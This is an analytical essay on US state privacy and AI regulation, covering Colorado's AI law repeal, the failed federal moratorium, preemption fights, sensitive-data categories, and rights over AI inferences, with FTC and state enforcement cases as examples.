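SB 26-189 replaced the AI part of Colorado's consumer protection statute but did not amend the Colorado Privacy Act. That act separately requires data protection assessments for risky profiling, as Virginia's law does. The requirement therefore appears to remain in force, and the apartment company would still have to assess its rent-payment model.

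The privacy law also gives the Denver applicant some of what the AI law lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies covered by the privacy law must disclose the logic of their profiling and whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. They must also offer the opt-out, except for decisions in which a person is closely involved. SB 26-189 doesn't explain how its notices fit with these requirements, and the law firm hoped the attorney general's rules would.

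After two years of work on a special AI law, Colorado's strongest preventive duties for private companies are in its privacy law. That law protects people only when they act in a personal or household capacity, so an employer that uses software to score job applicants must notify them under the AI law but does not have to assess the software under either law. The impact assessments in the 2024 act would have filled that gap.

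### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, a few days after Colorado's legislators ended their session without passing SB 318, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They put the proposal in a budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Zweifel-Keegan's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* analyzed how the proposal would affect privacy laws.

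The ban covered any state or local law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Read alone, that could include a great many general laws. But the proposal also had a "rule of construction", a clause on how to interpret the ban, which narrowed it considerably. Zweifel-Keegan found it hard to parse because it contained exceptions to exceptions. On his reading, it worked roughly like this:

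1. If a law's purpose is to remove legal obstacles to AI or streamline procedures for using it, the state can keep enforcing it.
2. For any other law, ask whether it imposes a substantive requirement on AI or automated decision systems, for example on their design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability. If not, the law survives.
3. If it does, ask where the requirement comes from. It survives if federal law imposes it, or if a general law applies it equally to other systems "that provide comparable functions".
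4. If neither is true, the state cannot enforce the requirement for ten years.

A separate test allowed fees if they were reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI and other systems.

Most provisions of a comprehensive state privacy law pass this test. People have the same right to see or delete their personal data whether a company keeps it in a filing system or feeds it to a neural network. The Colorado AI Act would have failed because it singled out AI systems.

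Zweifel-Keegan thought the ban would also have suspended the profiling opt-out. Most of the 19 states that then had comprehensive privacy laws included provisions that applied only to automated decisions, and the ban named "automated decision systems." Its definition covered software that replaces human decision-making or "materially influences" it, the test Colorado adopted a year later. States could have kept enforcing the rest of their privacy laws if courts separated the suspended clauses from the others.

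These laws treat all kinds of software alike, but the opt-out does not apply to a landlord who judges applications by hand. If courts compared how the laws treat software with how they treat people, the opt-out would look like a rule aimed at automation.

Two people who had worked on state privacy laws disagreed about whether the moratorium would affect those laws. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block its profiling provisions even though they never mention AI. He said prediction techniques run on a continuum from regression analysis to neural networks, with no boundary that a judge or jury could find. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, did not expect the moratorium to affect existing privacy laws. He argued mostly on practical grounds that it would start a big legal fight and that most companies could already comply. His prediction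 may be fair as a political judgment, but his reasons do not address Zweifel-Keegan's reading of the moratorium's text.

### The case for a single rule

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare a young industry from conflicting state rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, called it necessary for American leadership in AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked for a "learning period" to prevent "a patchwork of rushed regulatory solutions". Supporters compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access, which they said had helped the internet economy grow. Zweifel-Keegan thought the comparison had limits, because taxes on online sales are much more closely tied to interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate.

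Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told an IAPP event that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts. He contrasted them with AI bills, of which states had proposed more than 1,000 in six months, and thought that conflicting rules on frontier models would be "really damaging". This is a good reason to want uniform rules for frontier models, but a weak reason to suspend the right to opt out of profiling, which is part of the privacy laws he called manageable.

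State privacy regulators replied in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders that six state attorneys general also signed. They wrote that more than a dozen states already let people opt out of automated processing for decisions with legally significant effects, and that the moratorium threatened those rights. They called concerns about a patchwork of state laws "overstated" because states deliberately build on each other's laws. They also noted that federal health and financial privacy laws let states add stronger protections. They warned that a moratorium would leave a "regulatory vacuum" because Congress had no AI law to replace the suspended state laws.

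The vacuum argument is the regulators' best. Their point about consistency is largely true of privacy laws, nearly all of which share a template, but it is less convincing for automated decisions, which California and Colorado now define very differently. A national employer has to work out separately in each state whether a recruiter's involvement exempts its hiring software from the rules.

The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter and narrower version but withdrew her support a day later.

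### Preemption after the vote

The Trump administration then tried other approaches. An executive order in December 2025 aimed to preempt state AI laws (displace them with federal law). Rice and Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the order does not do this by itself, but it did lead to action in court. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the xAI case was the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order. In March 2026, the White House also published a framework that asked Congress for a federal standard. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a further proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had repealed it two months earlier.

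A federal privacy law could affect the tools discussed here more than the moratorium would have. The SECURE Data Act, which Rice and Zweifel-Keegan called House Republicans' "starting point", combines strong preemption with a minimal version of the rights that most states already provide. The moratorium would have suspended only the automated-decision clauses in state privacy laws, while a preemptive federal law could replace those laws entirely. Californians would have the most to lose because their rules go furthest beyond the common template.

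In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan described another attempt in June 2026, this time by attaching AI preemption to children's online safety bills, a priority for Republicans in both chambers. The White House was now negotiating with Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium. Her office promised that the deal would not include "blanket preemption" of all AI or child safety laws. Zweifel-Keegan thought White House involvement might help repair relations among Republicans, but he expected compromise to be hard. The House and Senate had very different versions of the main children's safety bill, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune had warned that many senators were worried about states' rights.

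Congress has passed neither the package nor the SECURE Data Act. That spring, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan advised privacy professionals, "Don't count on a federal uniform standard."

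## Sensitive data and what AI can infer

State rules on sensitive data depend on lists that include diagnoses but not ordinary data such as shopping histories. In an April 2024 column for the IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that AI was blurring the lines between data that can and cannot identify a person, and between sensitive and other data. Algorithms can infer intimate facts from ordinary records, which he compared to turning water into wine.

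In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, privacy researcher Jen King gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for heart-friendly dinner recipes. The developer's software classes that person as medically vulnerable, ads for medications follow, and the classification could eventually reach an insurer. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a paper on chatbot privacy, cites earlier research showing that language models can infer sensitive traits from innocuous text. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* adds that companies can also draw such inferences from data about other people, and that the person concerned can hardly anticipate or contest them.

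Users seem to consider more data sensitive than the state lists cover. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Virginia's list does not mention such conversations, so they get stricter protection only if they contain or reveal something on it.

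### The gossip test

Zweifel-Keegan wrote his column the week the FTC announced a settlement with Monument, an online service that treats alcohol addiction. Monument had promised to keep users' information "100% confidential", but according to the FTC, it disclosed data on as many as 84,000 people to advertising platforms, including Meta and Google, from 2020 to 2022. When someone signed up for a service, tracking tools on Monument's website recorded an event with a descriptive title, such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy", and sent it to the platforms with the person's email address and other identifiers.

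Monument hashed the email addresses it sent to Meta, using a formula to turn each one into a string of letters and numbers. But the formula always turns the same address into the same string, so a platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. DataGuidance notes that, according to the FTC, Monument knew Meta would match the addresses to Facebook accounts, and Meta's standard terms stated this. Arnold & Porter's *Monument Faces FTC and DOJ Action* (2024) explains that the complaint therefore treated the hashed addresses as personal information.

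To spot such problems in advance, Zweifel-Keegan suggested that companies think of the businesses they share data with as neighbors in a small town. Before sharing a fact, a company should imagine saying it aloud and ask whether the neighbor would find it worth gossiping about. His example was "Did you know that John signed up for alcohol addiction counseling?" The company should apply this test to what the recipient can infer, even when the data itself is only a hashed address and a custom field. If the inference would make good gossip, the company should consider whether its customers know about the sharing and can control it.

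The test covers some data that statutes may miss. Virginia's list of sensitive data includes data revealing a health diagnosis, but a company could argue that a payment for therapy reveals only treatment, not a diagnosis. Zweifel-Keegan also thought his aunt would comment on a neighbor's finances or video viewing, and neither is on Virginia's list.

He offered the test as an "initial gut check", and it works best when a company is about to send a known fact to a known recipient. Training a model is usually different because a developer may use millions of records, none of them worth gossiping about, and the sensitive conclusion emerges only when someone uses the model to make a prediction.

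The test also helps little when a company runs a model on its own data. Suppose the apartment company's rent-payment model gives lower scores to applicants who spend a lot at pharmacies. A sick applicant could lose the apartment even though the company told no one about her health and no employee knew she was ill. The profiling opt-out and the data protection assessment suit this problem better because they apply whether or not the company shares anything.

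Zweifel-Keegan came closer to addressing this problem in a later column on chatbots. Language models do not retain past conversations, so developers build apps that store them and feed relevant details back to the model. The apps may also log hidden steps the chatbot takes to produce an answer. He warned that rules about "inputs" and "outputs" might miss some risks, and he listed the use of chatbot inferences for advertising among the open policy questions. He expected reasonable experts to disagree about the answers and did not propose his own.

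### Acne and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Zweifel-Keegan made a different criticism of the categories. California's privacy regulator, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, had just announced a $45,000 fine against DataMasters, a Texas data broker, for failing to register under the Delete Act, a California law on businesses that trade in personal data. The company sold lists of people by health condition. In his IAPP column, Zweifel-Keegan noted that one list, labeled "Alzheimer's", purportedly had nearly half a million mailing addresses. Other lists covered acid reflux and tobacco use, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* reported that the company also sorted people by perceived race and political views.

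The regulator was clearly uncomfortable with the health lists, but the violation was DataMasters' failure to register. The company chose to stop dealing in Californians' data rather than register and process deletion requests.

Zweifel-Keegan argued that most people would see a difference between advertising to people with acne and advertising to people with a rare cancer, while privacy statutes make little or no distinction. Each state applies the same rule to every condition, whether that rule is a consent requirement or, in California, a right to limit use. He called this "one of the great ironies" of comprehensive privacy laws and warned that companies focused only on basic compliance would miss the larger point.

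He preferred the approach of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body. Its 2015 code required members to get opt-in consent before using sensitive health data for advertising, and gave six factors for deciding which health data were sensitive:

- how serious the condition is
- how narrowly it is defined
- how common it is
- whether an average person would consider it particularly private
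- whether people treat it with over-the-counter or prescription medicine
- whether changes in lifestyle can treat it, as opposed to medical care.

The code listed drug addiction, sexually transmitted diseases, mental health conditions, abortion and cancer as sensitive, and counted Alzheimer's as a mental health condition. Acne would probably not qualify, since it is common and people often treat it without a prescription. Bladder incontinence, another condition on DataMasters' lists, is harder to classify because it is common but also embarrassing, so two companies could apply the factors in good faith and disagree.

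For someone with Alzheimer's, the code added little to Virginia's law, since both require consent. It was stricter than California's statute, but it bound only the companies that joined. Zweifel-Keegan, who used to advise self-regulatory bodies, wrote that such codes also show regulators what counts as fair.

He saw similar attention to context in the FTC's cases. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that an advertising model standard for a cosmetics website can break this law on a mental health website, citing the FTC's action against BetterHelp, an online counseling service.

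In July 2025, California's attorney general reached a similar result on different legal grounds, in a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a medical information website. *California Attorney General Enters $1.55 Million CCPA Settlement with Healthline Media* (Marmor and Shively, 2025) describes how investigators opted out of tracking and found that the site still sent advertising companies the full titles of the articles they read. After viewing a page on Crohn's disease, one investigator saw a television ad for a Crohn's drug.

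Besides the broken opt-outs, the attorney general alleged a violation of "purpose limitation", the rule that a company may use data only in ways consumers would reasonably expect. Healthline's privacy policy disclosed that it shared data for advertising, but the attorney general argued that readers would not expect it to share such intimate data. This theory seems to cover every Californian who visited the site, including those who never opted out. In the complaint, the attorney general called the data "highly intimate" but, as Marmor and Shively point out, avoided saying whether it was legally sensitive.

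Zweifel-Keegan described the conduct in the two cases as almost identical, but BetterHelp's data was more revealing. Its users had sought counseling, while a Healthline reader might have been looking up a friend's illness. The Healthline case also weakens his criticism of privacy statutes. Their lists of sensitive data ignore context, but California's purpose limitation rule accounts for it, and Colorado and Connecticut have similar rules.

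### Categories or uses

CIPL's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) asks lawmakers to regulate sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive categories. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, which helps fund it along with more than 85 member companies. Many of those companies presumably have to follow the rules CIPL wants to change.

CIPL argues that developers often need sensitive data to build AI that works well. A bank cannot tell whether its mortgage software rejects too many people of one ethnicity unless it knows applicants' ethnicity. A self-driving car should recognize a pedestrian in a wheelchair, but its maker cannot ask everyone on the street for consent. Text from the web inevitably includes sensitive facts, and others become apparent only when a company combines several pieces of data. CIPL therefore wants developers to filter training data within reason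 rather than exclude all sensitive material.

Under its proposal, companies would assess the risks of all their uses of data. Lawmakers could still label some types of data "likely sensitive", but a company could overcome that label with a proper risk assessment and safeguards.

CIPL's strongest point is about testing for bias, but it does not require lawmakers to abandon categories. Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* describes an exception Connecticut added in 2025 that lets companies collect and use data internally to detect or correct bias in profiling, subject to safeguards. CIPL objects that lawmakers must keep writing new exceptions as new uses appear. That is a drawback, but CIPL's alternative relies on companies to assess themselves, and Virginia and California do not require anyone outside the company to review those assessments. Under that approach,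 a developer that wanted to train a model on health records would first decide for itself how sensitive they were.

Sensitive data categories also have critics outside industry. CIPL cites a 2024 article by privacy law scholar Daniel Solove, subtitled "Regulating Based on Harm and Risk Instead of Sensitive Data".

King, by contrast, has supported limits on the types of data companies collect about people, and said in *Jen King's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) that Americans want them. She singled out health data and pointed out that the federal health privacy law does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Her recipe example shows that limits on collection would not be enough unless they also covered inferences.

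Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, praised Connecticut's 2026 ban on selling precise location data. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a risk assessment because the company doesn't have to weigh benefits against risks. Maryland bans the sale of all sensitive data, and Oregon and Virginia ban the sale of precise location data, according to FPF's *Third Time's the Charm*. These bans combine the two approaches, since each prohibits one use of a particular category of data. They do not stop a company from using location data it already holds to infer that someone is ill.

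Zweifel-Keegan's position is more modest than CIPL's. He credited the statutes with "uniform minimum protections" and urged companies to do more than the statutes require, but he did not ask lawmakers to replace the categories of sensitive data.

### Rights over inferences

Some states now give people rights over what companies infer about them. California protects inferences as personal information. In August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $116,490 fine against LocateSmarter, an Iowa data broker whose records sometimes included inferences such as whether a person was "litigious". The fine was for registering late and for demanding part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of data sales, not for making the inferences.

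Colorado's privacy regulations require companies to include inferences when people ask to see their data, as Kim notes. Connecticut has had a similar rule since July 1, 2026, with an exception for trade secrets. A Connecticut resident who asked the chatbot for heart-friendly recipes could find out whether it had classed her as medically vulnerable, if the law covers the chatbot's developer.

She may have more trouble getting the classification deleted. In their 2026 slides, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan summarized another Connecticut change, in force since October 1, as "Deletion applies to consumer profiles and inferences". The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) is narrower. Its new deletion right covers publicly available information that a company has put up for sale or combined into a profile for users of a public website, along with inferences drawn from that information.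 If a people-search site guessed someone's income from property records, that person could have both the records and the guess deleted.

The chatbot developer drew its inference from her own request, so the new right does not apply. An older right lets her delete personal data "provided by, or obtained about" her, but the developer could argue that it created the inference rather than obtained it. The statute somewhat supports that argument, because it expressly mentions inferences in the right to see data but not in this part of the right to delete it.

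The same act makes it harder for companies to escape the law by using public records. Data created by combining personal data with public information no longer counts as publicly available, so a profile that mixes a customer's purchases with property records is personal data.

AI training gets less attention. California dropped its proposed opt-out from training, and Connecticut now requires companies to disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Removing people's data after a chatbot has used it may be technically difficult. Many apps store past conversations as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software can search for related material, and Zweifel-Keegan warned that personal information stored this way "does not lend itself well to deletion".
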